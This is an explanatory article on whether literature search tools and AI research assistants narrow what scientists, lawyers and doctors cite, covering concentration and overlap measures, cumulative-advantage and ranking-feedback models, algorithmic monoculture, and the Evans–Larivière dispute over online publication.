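# Do search and recommendation tools narrow what experts cite? Evidence from science, law and medicine

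## What do literature recommenders do, and how is narrowing measured?

A literature recommender is any tool that ranks, suggests or selects sources for an expert reader. Examples include Google Scholar, the list of similar articles beside an abstract in the medical database PubMed, and AI assistants that answer research questions with references. Scientists, lawyers and doctors find much of what they read through such tools, and they can cite only what they have found. This raises the worry that the tools narrow what a field relies on, either by concentrating citations on fewer works or by leading experts who use the same tool to read the same sources.

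A citation links a particular point in one document to another document. Färber and Jatowt (2020), in *Citation Recommendation*, write that authors cite mainly to back up a claim or to point to the source of a method, dataset or concept, so that readers can follow the text and the originators get credit. Citations can have greater consequences in law and medicine. A lawyer cites a judgment because a court may have to follow it, and a clinical guideline cites a trial as evidence for the treatment it recommends.

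A field's citation network consists of its works and the links between them. Each work has incoming links, which are the citations it receives, and outgoing links, which make up its reference list. Most measures of narrowing start from either citations or reference lists.

### From a question to a reference list

The researchers interviewed for *LitForager* (2025) usually began a literature search with a few "seed papers" from a colleague, an adviser or a conference talk, and some then used a tool that suggests papers like the one they were reading. Computing researchers who write survey articles described a similar process in *Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (2025). They queried databases, followed the references of foundational papers, took tips from contacts and kept an eye on prominent research groups. They then used their own judgement to decide which papers to keep, and rarely wrote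 down their criteria. A reference list therefore depends on which papers an author finds and which of those the author keeps, and most recommenders act only on the first.

In *Researchers' Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions*, Jarvis and Penny (2025) report a survey, conducted for the publisher Springer Nature, that asked about 3,800 researchers how they find literature. Respondents could choose several answers: 65% chose specialist search engines such as Google Scholar, 46% publishers' platforms, 41% library databases, 36% colleagues and 23% AI tools, nearly always alongside another source. The respondents came from Springer Nature's own sites and panel, which probably inflates the figure for publishers' platforms.

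A 2026 survey by Kudos, a company that works with scholarly publishers, asked 11,500 researchers where they start looking for scholarly information. Ten percent started in an AI tool and 25% in a general search engine, according to Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds*. The headline's "third" seems to combine these two groups, which counts everyone who starts in a general search engine as using AI to find information. However, 40% of the researchers believed that people write or curate the AI overviews in search engines, so researchers may well underreport their own use of AI.

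### The main kinds of recommender

**Keyword search with ranking** finds documents that contain the query's words and sorts them by a formula, which may also weigh dates and citation counts. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) point out in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* that the ranking in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, favours direct title matches and highly cited papers with recent dates. Keyword search works badly where molecular biologists and chemists have different names for the same concept. Semantic search avoids this problem by using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and returning the documents nearest to the query.

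Databases now mix these methods. *AI Search capabilities in Scopus are expanding* (Tay, 2026) separates three layers that vendors all sell as "AI search". In one, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) interprets the question and infers likely filters. In another, software rewrites the question as a Boolean query, joining concepts with AND and synonyms with OR. The third uses embeddings to match papers to the question. Each layer can fail on its own. For example, a well-formed Boolean query will return irrelevant papers if the language model has misinterpreted the question.

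**Related-article lists** show papers similar to a given one. If they compare text, a paper that nobody has cited can appear as easily as a famous one. They may also use citations, matching papers that cite the same earlier works or that later papers cite together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats text and citations as complementary evidence, since citation links can reveal a relationship that the wording does not show.

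**Recommendation from readers' behaviour** usually relies on clicks, downloads and citations because explicit ratings are laborious to collect, as *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) explains. The common version, collaborative filtering, finds readers with similar records and offers each what the others chose. Their next clicks are then added to the training data. *WisPaper* (2025) describes a personalised service that picks three to five papers overnight for a researcher's feed, then adjusts the next day's feed based on what the researcher saves or likes. Because science has far more papers than readers, many papers have no record of reader behaviour.

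**Citation suggestion** recommends works to cite in a given passage of an author's draft. Färber and Jatowt give the example of a sentence crediting generative adversarial networks, a type of image-producing AI, with advances in the synthesis of human images. A good system would suggest the paper that introduced the networks and another reference for the claim about progress. This task is stricter than recommending something worth reading, because the work has to support what the passage says. Developers usually test such systems against the citations in existing papers, so a system scores well when it reproduces what earlier authors cited.

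**AI assistants** take in a question and give out a written answer with its sources already chosen. Tay, in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, sorts search tools along two lines: whether they retrieve once or in repeated rounds, and whether they return ranked documents or a generated answer with citations. Ai2 Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI, generates answers, and Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa set out its steps:

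1. Asta turns the question into two queries, a keyword search over about 108 million abstracts and a semantic search over passages from more than 12 million open-access papers.
2. Ranking models cut the haul, at most 256 passages and 20 abstracts, to the 50 most relevant passages.
3. Asta extracts quotations from these passages, groups them by theme and writes a section on each group, with citations attached to the claims.

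The answer can cite papers that the search did not retrieve if the quoted passages cite them.

The last selection is hard to reconstruct from outside. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation, and for half of them the report cited more papers than the search stage had marked as relevant. When they repeated the questions four days later, 95.5% of the original references came back for one question and 34.2% for another. Ten questions from a single field is a small test, but Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, also found that results varied between repeated runs across four other widely available tools. Colleagues who share a tool may therefore get rather different references even when they ask it the same question.

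A reader can scroll down a ranked list to see the lower-ranked works. An assistant, however, can combine retrieval, selection, ranking and synthesis in one response (*Eliot*, 2026). It then makes some of the decisions about which works to keep, as well as finding them.

### Three things called narrowing

Writers on this subject use "narrowing" for at least three different changes. Citation concentration means that citations gather on a small number of works. Homogenization means that different authors, or different tools, select increasingly similar sources. The third is a shrinking range of topics or viewpoints. People often switch between these meanings, which is a mistake because one change can occur without the others.

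Suppose four authors each cite two of four papers, A, B, C and D. If two authors cite A and B and the other two cite C and D, each paper has two citations, so there is no concentration, yet every author's reference list is identical to one other author's. If the authors instead cite A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, each paper still has two citations, but no two lists match.

This independence has a limit. A paper with $c$ citations creates $c(c-1)/2$ pairs of lists that share it, so within one closed set of lists the citation counts determine the average number of shared references per pair. In both arrangements above, that average is four shared references over six pairs. The overlap can still be concentrated in a few near-identical pairs or spread thinly across all of them. If two rival tools each direct their users to a different set of papers, the result looks like the first arrangement,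 and citation counts alone are not enough to detect it.

The range of topics cited is even less closely tied to concentration and overlap. A hundred authors could each cite different papers on the same protein, which would show no concentration or overlap but hardly any range. Conversely, citations could be concentrated on three papers that present rival theories.

Studies of real literatures also find narrowing on one measure but not on another. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, the spread of topics within a paper shrank by 0.0144 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small but statistically clear decline. The spread of the works those papers cited held steady or widened slightly, though the evidence for widening is weak because it disappears under a stricter estimate of the error. *Shorter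 Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References* (2019) covers a longer period and reports that authors cited across fields more often and also cited high-impact papers at a higher rate.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, measured range and concentration separately in natural-science papers that use AI methods. They placed papers in an embedding space and measured the range of topics in a sampled batch by its "diameter". The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI-using papers than for other papers, and citations to AI-using papers were more unequal. But the group formed by a single AI-using paper and the works citing it covered 3.46% more of the space than the equivalent group for other papers, so the range of topics can shrink at one level and grow at another. The study concerns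 AI as a research method, for instance in analysing data, so it is not direct evidence about recommenders.

Viewpoint is the hardest to measure. Two papers that contradict each other may share a topic, a vocabulary and most of their references, in which case neither embeddings nor citation counts will distinguish them.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market power, is the sum of the squared shares of citations that each work holds:

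$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

It equals 1 when one work receives all the citations. Its reciprocal is the number of equally cited works that would give the same value.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally citations are distributed among works. It is based on a curve that plots the cumulative share of citations against the cumulative share of works, ordered from least to most cited. If all works were cited equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve, and it ranges from 0 for perfect equality towards 1 as inequality increases. Two simpler measures are the share of works never cited and the top-decile share, which is the share of all citations that goes to the most cited tenth of works.

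| Invented literature | HHI | Gini | Never cited | Top-decile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten papers with 2 citations each | 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Ten papers, one with 11 citations and nine with 1 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0% | 55% |
| Twenty papers with 2 citations each | 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Twenty papers, ten with 2 citations and ten with none | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50% | 20% |

The even and lopsided sets of ten papers both have 20 citations. In the lopsided set, one paper has 55% of them and the other nine have 5% each, so HHI is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, about the same as for three equally cited papers. The share of papers never cited is zero in both sets, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

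HHI is 0.10 for ten equally cited papers and 0.05 for twenty, so it can fall simply because the literature has grown. Adding ten uncited papers to the original ten leaves HHI at 0.10, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum, but raises Gini from 0 to 0.50, even though no author has changed a reference. Different distributions can also produce the same Gini value, as *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) mentions. For example, Gini is also 0.50 when one of ten papers takes 60% of the citations and the other nine share the rest equally. The same score can therefore describe a field dominated by one paper or a field where half the papers go uncited, which are different problems.

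The serious practical difficulty is that the numbers of articles and citations grow over time. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, point out that if a year's 1,000 articles receive only 500 citations, at most half of them can have been cited, whatever anyone's citing habits. With 1,000 citations, all of them could have been. To see how far growth distorts other measures, they simulated authors whose citing habits never change. They divided articles into four tiers, from the top 1% and the next 9% down to the bottom 70%. An article in one tier was always four times as likely to attract a given citation as an article in the tier below, so one in the top 1% was 64 times as likely to attract it as one in the bottom 70%. They then ran the simulation with the real yearly totals of articles and citations. The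 Gini coefficient fell as the totals rose, although the inequality built into the simulation was constant. This bias was largest for the share of articles ever cited and smallest, at least in large fields, for the share of articles needed to account for the top 20% of citations.

They correct for this by drawing random samples from each later year, matched to the number of articles and citations in a base year, and computing the measures on those samples. The dispute over whether online search concentrated citations depends partly on this correction. The same reasoning helps interpret a comparison by Hao and colleagues, who found a Gini coefficient of 0.754 for citations to AI-using papers and 0.690 for others. The AI-using papers receive about twice as many citations a year, which should lower their coefficient, so the gap is probably not an artefact of citation volume.

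### Measuring reference overlap

The crudest measure of homogenization is the number of references that two lists share. That number tends to rise when lists get longer, and they have: the average went from 11 references to 35.4 over the period that *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References* covers. Researchers therefore usually adjust for length. The formula in *Complex Systems Science* (2012) is a common choice, with $R_i$ and $R_j$ for the two sets of references:

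$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|R_i \cap R_j|}{\sqrt{|R_i|\,|R_j|}}$$

Cosine similarity between two reference lists is 0 when they share no references and 1 when they are identical. Lists of 20 and 45 references with 6 in common score 6/√(20 × 45) = 6/30, or 0.2.

Some studies divide by the length of only one list, which changes the result. Asta's most stable answer repeated 21 of its 22 original references, which gives the 95.5%. The formula above gives 0.88 because it also counts the 26 entries in the second list. For the least stable answer, the formula gives a higher value, 0.39 instead of 34.2%.

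Values between ordinary papers can be far lower. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (2025) compared highly cited papers with the papers citing them and found an average overlap of 0.09 in 2000 and 0.02 in 2016. Some of that decline is expected because later papers can cite work that did not exist when the older paper appeared. Reference lists within a field also do not always grow more alike. *A diachronic study of historiography* (2018) found that the network linking history articles through shared references became steadily less connected.

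An overlap score also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two authors who each pick 20 references at random from the same 50 papers will share an average of 8, but if they pick from the same 5,000 papers, they will share an average of 0.08. If an experiment gives people or language models the same short list of candidates, their choices will overlap heavily by chance, so only the overlap beyond that is evidence of homogenization.

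## How could a recommender narrow what gets cited?

Citations concentrate on a few works even without search engines, because scientists notice what other scientists have already noticed. A recommender can strengthen or weaken that tendency, and it can also make its users' choices more alike. Theorists disagree about the direction of these effects, mainly because their models use different assumptions about rankings, queries and readers.

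### Cumulative advantage

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened mostly when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given".

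Merton's Matthew effect concerns the reputations of people rather than papers, but he also explained how reputation affects what scientists read. Scientists could not keep up with their journals. By one estimate, a chemist read about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers therefore looked for cues about what deserved attention, and among psychologists the author's identity accounted for 15% to 23% of their choices of articles. A citation count is a similar cue, and a search engine can show it beside every result.

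The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), turned the idea into a model that applies to papers. The chance that a paper gets the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Price counted publication itself as a first citation, since otherwise an uncited paper could never get started. If paper $i$ has $c_i$ citations, its chance is

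$$P(i) = \frac{c_i + 1}{\sum_j (c_j + 1)}$$

In Price's model, a paper with nine citations is thus ten times as likely as an uncited one to receive the next citation. This rule is milder than the verse in Matthew, which says that those who have little will lose even that. An uncited paper loses nothing in the model, but its chance of receiving the next citation falls as other papers are cited.

The rule predicts that citations will be distributed very unequally. For the citations made in a single year, Price expected the number of papers with $n$ citations to fall roughly as $1/n^3$, so papers with 20 citations would be one-eighth as common as papers with 10. Counts from a one-year citation index gave an exponent of 3.2, close to the predicted 3.

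The rule's good fit does not explain why well-cited papers attract more citations, and those papers may just be better. Price also saw that the rule could not account for how a paper gets its first citations. At the growth rate of the time, a paper needed about 14 citations before it could expect one new citation a year. Price concluded that colleagues judge a paper soon after it appears, and that this first burst of citations usually determines how much it is cited later. A tool that affects who sees a paper in its first months could therefore affect its citations for decades.

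### The ranking feedback loop

Price's model contains no search tool. Adding one can create a loop:

1. The tool ranks papers partly by their past citations.
2. Readers look mostly at the top of the list.
3. They cite some of what they read.
4. The tool counts the new citations the next time it ranks the papers.

Färber and colleagues describe this loop for scholarly search. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, compare it to an ant trail, where each ant follows the strongest scent and adds its own. They suspect that platforms rely on citation counts because highly cited results look safe and draw few complaints, even if searchers miss more relevant papers. This is an inference, since the companies keep their ranking formulas private.

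Suppose two equally good papers on the same topic have 11 and 10 citations. The tool lists the first above the second, and the higher-listed paper receives 70 of the next 100 citations. The papers end with 81 and 40, so the order has increased the lead from one citation to 41. If the tool had shuffled the order evenly, each paper would have received about 50 of the new citations, and they would have ended near 61 and 60.

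Under Price's rule, the two papers would have received about 52 and 48 of the next 100 citations on average, leaving them with about 63 and 58, almost the same ratio as before. Ranking has a stronger effect because position depends only on which paper is ahead, not on how far ahead it is, so a lead of one citation gives a paper the full advantage of first place.

Luck can also affect which paper finishes ahead. If the tool updates its order after every citation, a few early citations can bring the second paper level, and it has about a one-in-five chance of finishing ahead. Its final lead would then be nearly as large as the first paper's would have been, so the citation counts would be poor evidence of which paper is better. Overtaking gets harder as the gap grows. Varga (2022), in *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, simulated this for whole literatures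 and found that the more concentrated past citations are, the more closely new citations follow them.

The 70:30 split is invented, and only experiments can establish how strongly position affects what people cite.

### Copied references

Authors can also create cumulative advantage by copying references from each other's lists. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) traced this copying through misprints. A 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors rarely make the same error independently, so most of them must have copied it.

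Dividing 45 by 196 gives 0.23, a first estimate of the share of citations whose authors took the details from the original paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury then ran simulations for twelve famous papers, to allow for the small number of misprints. The estimated share of copied citations ranged from 51% to 90%, and was above two-thirds for ten of the twelve papers. They conclude that about 70% to 90% of scientific citations are copied, a bold generalisation from twelve papers chosen because they were famous enough to accumulate misprinted citations.

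Someone who copies a reference from another paper's list may still have read the cited paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit they cannot rule this out, though they go on to call the copiers "non-readers".

Their model of a "random-citing scientist" explains how copying concentrates citations. An author picks a few papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. A paper with 50 citations appears in 50 reference lists, so the author is 50 times as likely to find it this way as to find a paper with one citation. Well-cited papers therefore gain citations in proportion to the number they already have, much as in Price's rule, even though nobody in the model compares citation counts or judges quality.

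Recommenders can automate this process by following citation links or, like Asta, by taking references from the passages they quote. This helps when the cited work is the original source of a claim, but it also favours works that already appear in many reference lists.

### Wider for each reader, narrower for the group

People who say a recommender has broadened their reading may be right even if the reading of the whole group has narrowed. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) showed that a recommender can make each customer's purchases more diverse while making total sales less so, because it helps customers discover new products but often pushes similar customers towards the same ones. The blogger Tom Slee, in *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), used this result to answer readers who objected that Netflix had shown them many unfamiliar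 films.

A recommender can concentrate citations even as each researcher cites more papers. For example, four researchers each cite two papers, with no overlap. A tool then recommends the same two additional papers to all four, and they cite both. Each researcher now cites four papers instead of two, and the group cites ten instead of eight. But the two recommended papers receive half of the 16 citations, and HHI, a measure of concentration, rises from 0.125 to 0.156. Any two reference lists now share half their entries, up from none.

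If the tool had recommended different papers to each researcher, their lists would have grown just as much without overlapping. Fleder and Hosanagar likewise found that basic design choices affect the outcome for sales. A customer can buy anything that appeals, but an author needs a source that supports a particular sentence, so a tool has less power to make the reference lists of authors writing on different topics overlap.

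### Algorithmic monoculture

A tool can make people's choices more alike without using citation counts. If many people rely on one algorithm, they share its errors as well as its strengths. Critics compare this to farming, where one pathogen can wipe out a crop that everyone grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether shared reliance on one algorithm can do harm even without a sudden shock like that.

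In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators make independent errors. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm may do best to adopt the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. This result needs two conditions:

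- **Independence has value.** When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. A firm that chooses second and shares its rival's ranking always gets that ranking's second choice. With an equally accurate ranking of its own, it would get its own first choice whenever the two disagreed.
- **A weaker rival is better.** The firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then tends to leave better candidates behind.

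Under the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will use it too only if it is sufficiently more accurate than a human. When the algorithm is just accurate enough, the firm gains almost nothing by switching to it, but under the second condition the firm is hurt by its rival's better ranking. The same is true of the rival, so both firms end up worse off than if neither used it.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three candidates, one version of their model gives a loss of about 4%. With three firms and four candidates whose values range from 0 to 1, each firm's hire is worth about 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They can construct much worse cases, but they also describe a standard model of ranking errors in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, both firms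 gain from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models.

Many authors can cite the same paper, whereas a job candidate hired by one employer is no longer available to the others. The hiring result therefore does not carry over directly, but the correlation between choices does. Suppose five authors search in their own ways, and each has a 20% chance of missing an important paper. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all switch to a single tool that misses only 10% of such papers and gives everyone the same results, each author will miss fewer papers, but all five will miss the same paper one time in ten.

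This example exaggerates the contrast, because authors who trained in the same laboratories share blind spots before they use any tool. Several AI assistants also give answers that vary from run to run, which makes their users' choices less correlated. But using a variety of tools helps little if the tools, or the language models inside them, recommend the same papers.

### How search could spread citations

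Other researchers expected search engines to make popular web pages even more popular, but traffic data did not fit. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) first considered a web without search engines. People there find pages by following links, so a page with ten times as many incoming links gets about ten times the traffic. Similarly, a reader who follows references will come across papers in proportion to their citations.

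They then added a search engine that ranks pages by popularity. Traffic $t$ depends on the number of incoming links $k$ as

$$t \sim k^{\alpha\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how steeply clicks fall further down the results and $\beta$ how strongly links affect rank. Data from the search engine AltaVista gave an $\alpha$ of about 1.6, and a crawl of the web gave a $\beta$ of about 1.1. Their product is about 1.8, so a page with ten times the links should get about 63 times the traffic. This is the feedback loop in mathematical form.

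Measured traffic across 28,164 web pages instead grew more slowly than the number of links, with an exponent of about 0.8 over much of the range. A page with ten times as many links got only about six times the traffic, which is less than the model without search engines predicts.

Fortunato and colleagues attribute the gap to the specificity of queries. The simple model assumes every search returns every page on the web, but most queries match only a tiny fraction. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives the arithmetic. With an $\alpha$ of 1.63, the top page in a list of 10,000 is about 3.3 million times as likely to get a click as the last. If a specific query returns only ten pages, including those two, the ratio is about 43. An obscure page can come first if the pages that outrank it do not match the query.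 When the researchers added a realistic mix of broad and specific queries, the model closely matched the measured traffic.

This result may not apply to citations. The data covered all visits by people who had installed a particular browser toolbar, including visits that didn't begin with a search, and measured visits rather than links or citations. The model also assumes that popular pages are no more likely than others to match a query. That is doubtful for scholarly literature, where a famous review or methods paper may match hundreds of specific queries and rank first each time. Specific queries also spread attention only across different questions, so two authors who ask the same narrow question may still get the same list.

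The long-tail argument is another reason to expect search to spread citations. The "long tail" is the mass of items that each interest only a few people. Researchers generally know the famous papers in their field already, so a search engine saves them little effort there. An obscure paper on a narrow problem might once have taken a day to find in printed indexes, and now takes a minute. Faster search should therefore help obscure papers most. Dunivin and Smaldino expect semantic search to extend this benefit to relevant work in other fields.

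But easy search also returns more papers than anyone can read, so readers again face the problem Merton described. They need a cue for choosing what to read, and the tool shows them rank and citation counts. Varga suggests that easier searching has probably helped researchers find less popular papers that interest them, while recommenders that use citation counts have possibly increased the concentration of citations among the most cited papers. Both effects can occur together, because more papers can receive a few citations each while the most cited papers take a larger share of the total.

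### What decides the direction

The results of these models depend mostly on three assumptions: how much popularity affects the ranking, how specific the queries are and how far readers scroll. We can rerun the example of the papers with 11 and 10 citations, changing one assumption at a time.

| How the next 100 citations arise | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks by citations, and the top result gets 70 | 81 | 40 |
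| The tool ranks half the searches by citations and shuffles the rest | 71 | 50 |
| Specific queries that match only one paper bring 30 citations to each; the top result gets 70% of the other 40 | 69 | 52 |
| Readers scroll further, so the top result gets only 55 | 66 | 55 |
| All three changes apply together | 62 | 59 |
| No tool: citations follow Price's rule | 63 | 58 |

Each change narrows the gap, but only the combination brings it below the gap that Price's rule would produce without a tool. The same search engine could therefore concentrate citations in a field where people type broad queries and stop at the first result, and spread them in a field where people search narrowly and read on. The effect also depends on what the tool replaces. A search that moderately favours popular papers may be an improvement on following references, which already favours well-cited papers, but it may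 not be an improvement on browsing every article in a new journal issue.

In Fortunato and colleagues' formula, if users scroll far enough to bring $\alpha$ below about 0.9, even broad searches spread traffic more evenly than links do, because with $\beta$ at 1.1 the product of the two is less than 1. For the AltaVista users, $\alpha$ was 1.6, far above that threshold.

AI assistants change all three conditions. A question written in full sentences can be more specific than a few keywords, which should help obscure papers. But a paper ranked just too low to be included in a written answer gets no exposure, even if the reader would have looked further down a list of results. How much popularity counts depends on the search engine behind the assistant and on the language model's own biases, which users cannot see.

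## Did citations become more concentrated after search moved online?

Journals began to move online in the 1990s, and researchers began to search for papers instead of leafing through printed issues. If search tools concentrate citations, citations should have become more concentrated after this change. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether they did, partly because they measured different things.

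### Evans's case for narrowing

The sociologist James Evans opened the dispute with *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), which combined two databases. One recorded citations from 1945 to 2005 in about 6,000 highly cited journals. The other listed which journals readers could get online from 1998 to 2005, whether they had to pay, and how many years of back issues they could see. Together the databases covered 34 million articles, with 26 million from journals that had come online by 2006 and another 8 million that cited them.

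Evans used fixed-effects regressions to test whether citation patterns changed as more back issues went online. These regressions compare each journal or subfield only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences, such as one journal always attracting more citations than another. Evans also controlled for a general trend over the years, the length of the citing articles and the number of references in them. The analysis of the age of references included a measure of how old the words in article titles were, in case scientists cited newer work only because they had moved on to newer subjects.

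| Extra years of issues online | Outcome for an average journal or subfield | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, paid and free | Average age of references | 5.6 years | under 4.5 years |
| 5, paid and free | Different articles cited in a journal, per year | 600 | 200 |
| 5, paid and free | Different articles cited in a subfield, per year | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 5, paid and free | Different journals cited in a subfield, per year | 19 | 16 |
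| 10, paid only | HHI of citations within a journal | 0.088 | 0.105 |

These figures are the model's predictions, not counts. The number of different articles that authors cited rose every year, and Evans claims it would have risen more if the journals had stayed print-only. The predicted fall from 600 to 200 is steep, equivalent to losing about a fifth of the articles with each extra year online.

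The rise in HHI, the sum of squared citation shares, is harder to interpret. The average HHI of 0.088 is what about 11 equally cited articles would give, yet authors cited 632 different articles a year in the average journal. Journals with few citations must therefore raise the average considerably, because their citations can go to only a few articles. The increase of nearly 20% in that average may not describe large journals well.

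Evans also checked whether authors were spreading their citations over new papers while agreeing faster on the classics, but he found that they cited a narrower range of both. Each extra year online was associated with a 9% drop in the number of different articles cited from the previous year, and a 7% drop for articles from the previous 20 or 30 years.

Evans's explanation is that printed indexes covered little more than titles and authors, so readers had to leaf through issues and came across older and loosely related work on the way. Evans concluded that "one of the chief values of print library research is poor indexing". Online search lets readers skip the browsing, and links between articles then lead them to whatever other authors already cite. As a result, Evans argued, a field reaches agreement sooner and soon forgets ideas that don't catch on early.

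However, the data record how many years of a journal were online, not whether researchers searched for articles. Evans relied on earlier studies of library use for the claim that searching was replacing browsing. Google Scholar launched in late 2004, about a year before the data end, so the results mostly concern publishers' websites and databases such as JSTOR.

The effect was strongest in the life sciences and less noticeable in business and legal scholarship, according to *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), a University of Chicago press release.

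Critics soon proposed other explanations for the results. *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (Open Access News, 2008) reproduced an analysis by Bill Hooker, who pointed out that free access slightly reduced concentration within journals, while paid access increased it. Hooker suspected that rising subscription prices caused the increase, because libraries that cancel journals keep the same "must have" titles. But free access increased concentration on the central journals of a subfield, which doesn't fit this explanation.

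*Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?* (Harnad, 2008) offers a more favorable explanation. Researchers used to cite what their libraries could afford. Once they could read everything, they could replace second-best sources with the best ones, which would also concentrate citations. Evans's regressions can't rule this out because they include no measure of an article's quality.

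### The reply from Montreal

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) answered Evans with a much simpler analysis in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They counted the citations that about 27 million papers received within two and five years of publication, and tracked three measures of concentration over the century.

At the start of the 20th century, between 10% and 20% of papers were cited at least once within two years. By 2005, the share was 80% in medicine, 60% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences. Citations also spread across more of the literature. In medicine, the most cited papers that together received 80% of citations made up 24% of all papers in 1990 and 33% in 2005. That share rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. HHI, the measure Evans had used, fell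 through most of the 20th century.

The humanities were the exception, showing no clear trend. In 2005, 7.2% of humanities papers received 80% of citations. Humanities scholars often cite books instead of articles, so these figures may be a poor measure of what they read.

Larivière and colleagues called their evidence "practically irrefutable" and concluded that Evans's effect was either marginal or an artefact.

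### Why both can be right

Evans estimated the effect of online availability, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend. Suppose authors in a subfield cite 10,000 different articles a year before its journals go online and 15,000 afterwards, but would have cited 20,000 if the journals had stayed in print. Larivière and colleagues would report an increase of 5,000 articles, and Evans would report that going online reduced the number by 5,000. A post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, defended Evans's study on similar grounds, saying that the study related citations to the date journals went online. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on online availability, so their results could not directly disprove the link.

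They still had a reasonable argument. Most journals were online by 2005, so an effect as large as Evans's should have been visible in the totals unless something equally large offset it.

Growth in the literature could explain the long decline in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, because such growth lowers HHI by itself. Larivière and colleagues accepted that the decline "simply reflects" this growth. HHI rose during both World Wars, when scientists published fewer papers and authors had fewer to cite.

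Growth in the number of papers and citations affects their other measures too. Kim and colleagues applied their correction for this growth to citations from 1996 to 2014 in health, the social sciences, the humanities, and mathematics and computing. In each field, most of the apparent decline in inequality disappeared. Much of the spread in citations after 1990 may therefore have come from growth, with little change in how authors choose what to cite. Some decline remained after the correction, so the result does not support Evans's finding that citations became more concentrated. Even if a paper gets its only citation because more people are writing, someone has still read it.

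### More papers cited, and a stronger top

Varga reconciled much of the dispute by looking at the top and bottom of the citation distribution separately. The data covered references from 1970 to 2019 between journals in the Science Citation Index, which excludes the social sciences and humanities.

The share of papers with at least a few citations fell slightly until the mid-1990s and then rose sharply. Among papers with at least two citations, Varga found that citations became more concentrated for most of the period, as measured by the Gini coefficient. When Varga included uncited papers, the coefficient instead fell steeply from the mid-1990s.

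An invented set of ten papers shows how this can happen. In the earlier year, five papers have four citations each and the other five have none. In the later year, one has 12 and the other nine have two each.

| Measure | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with a citation | 50% | 100% |
| Share of papers needed for 80% of citations | 40% | 70% |
| HHI | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gini, all ten papers | 0.50 | 0.30 |
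| Gini, papers with at least two citations | 0 | 0.30 |
| Share of citations going to the top paper | 20% | 40% |

This change would seem better to someone worried about neglected papers and worse to someone worried about a dominant paper. HHI doesn't change because the two effects cancel out.

Leaving out the least cited papers could create part of Varga's upward trend. When citations are scarce, most papers above the cut-off have only two or three, so they look nearly equal, and the gaps widen as citations become more plentiful. Reference lists did grow, by about 2.9% a year. But Varga also measured how quickly papers become rarer as citation counts rise, starting from ten citations. This measure should largely avoid the problem, since it would stay about the same if every paper's count doubled, and it changed in the same way as the Gini coefficient.

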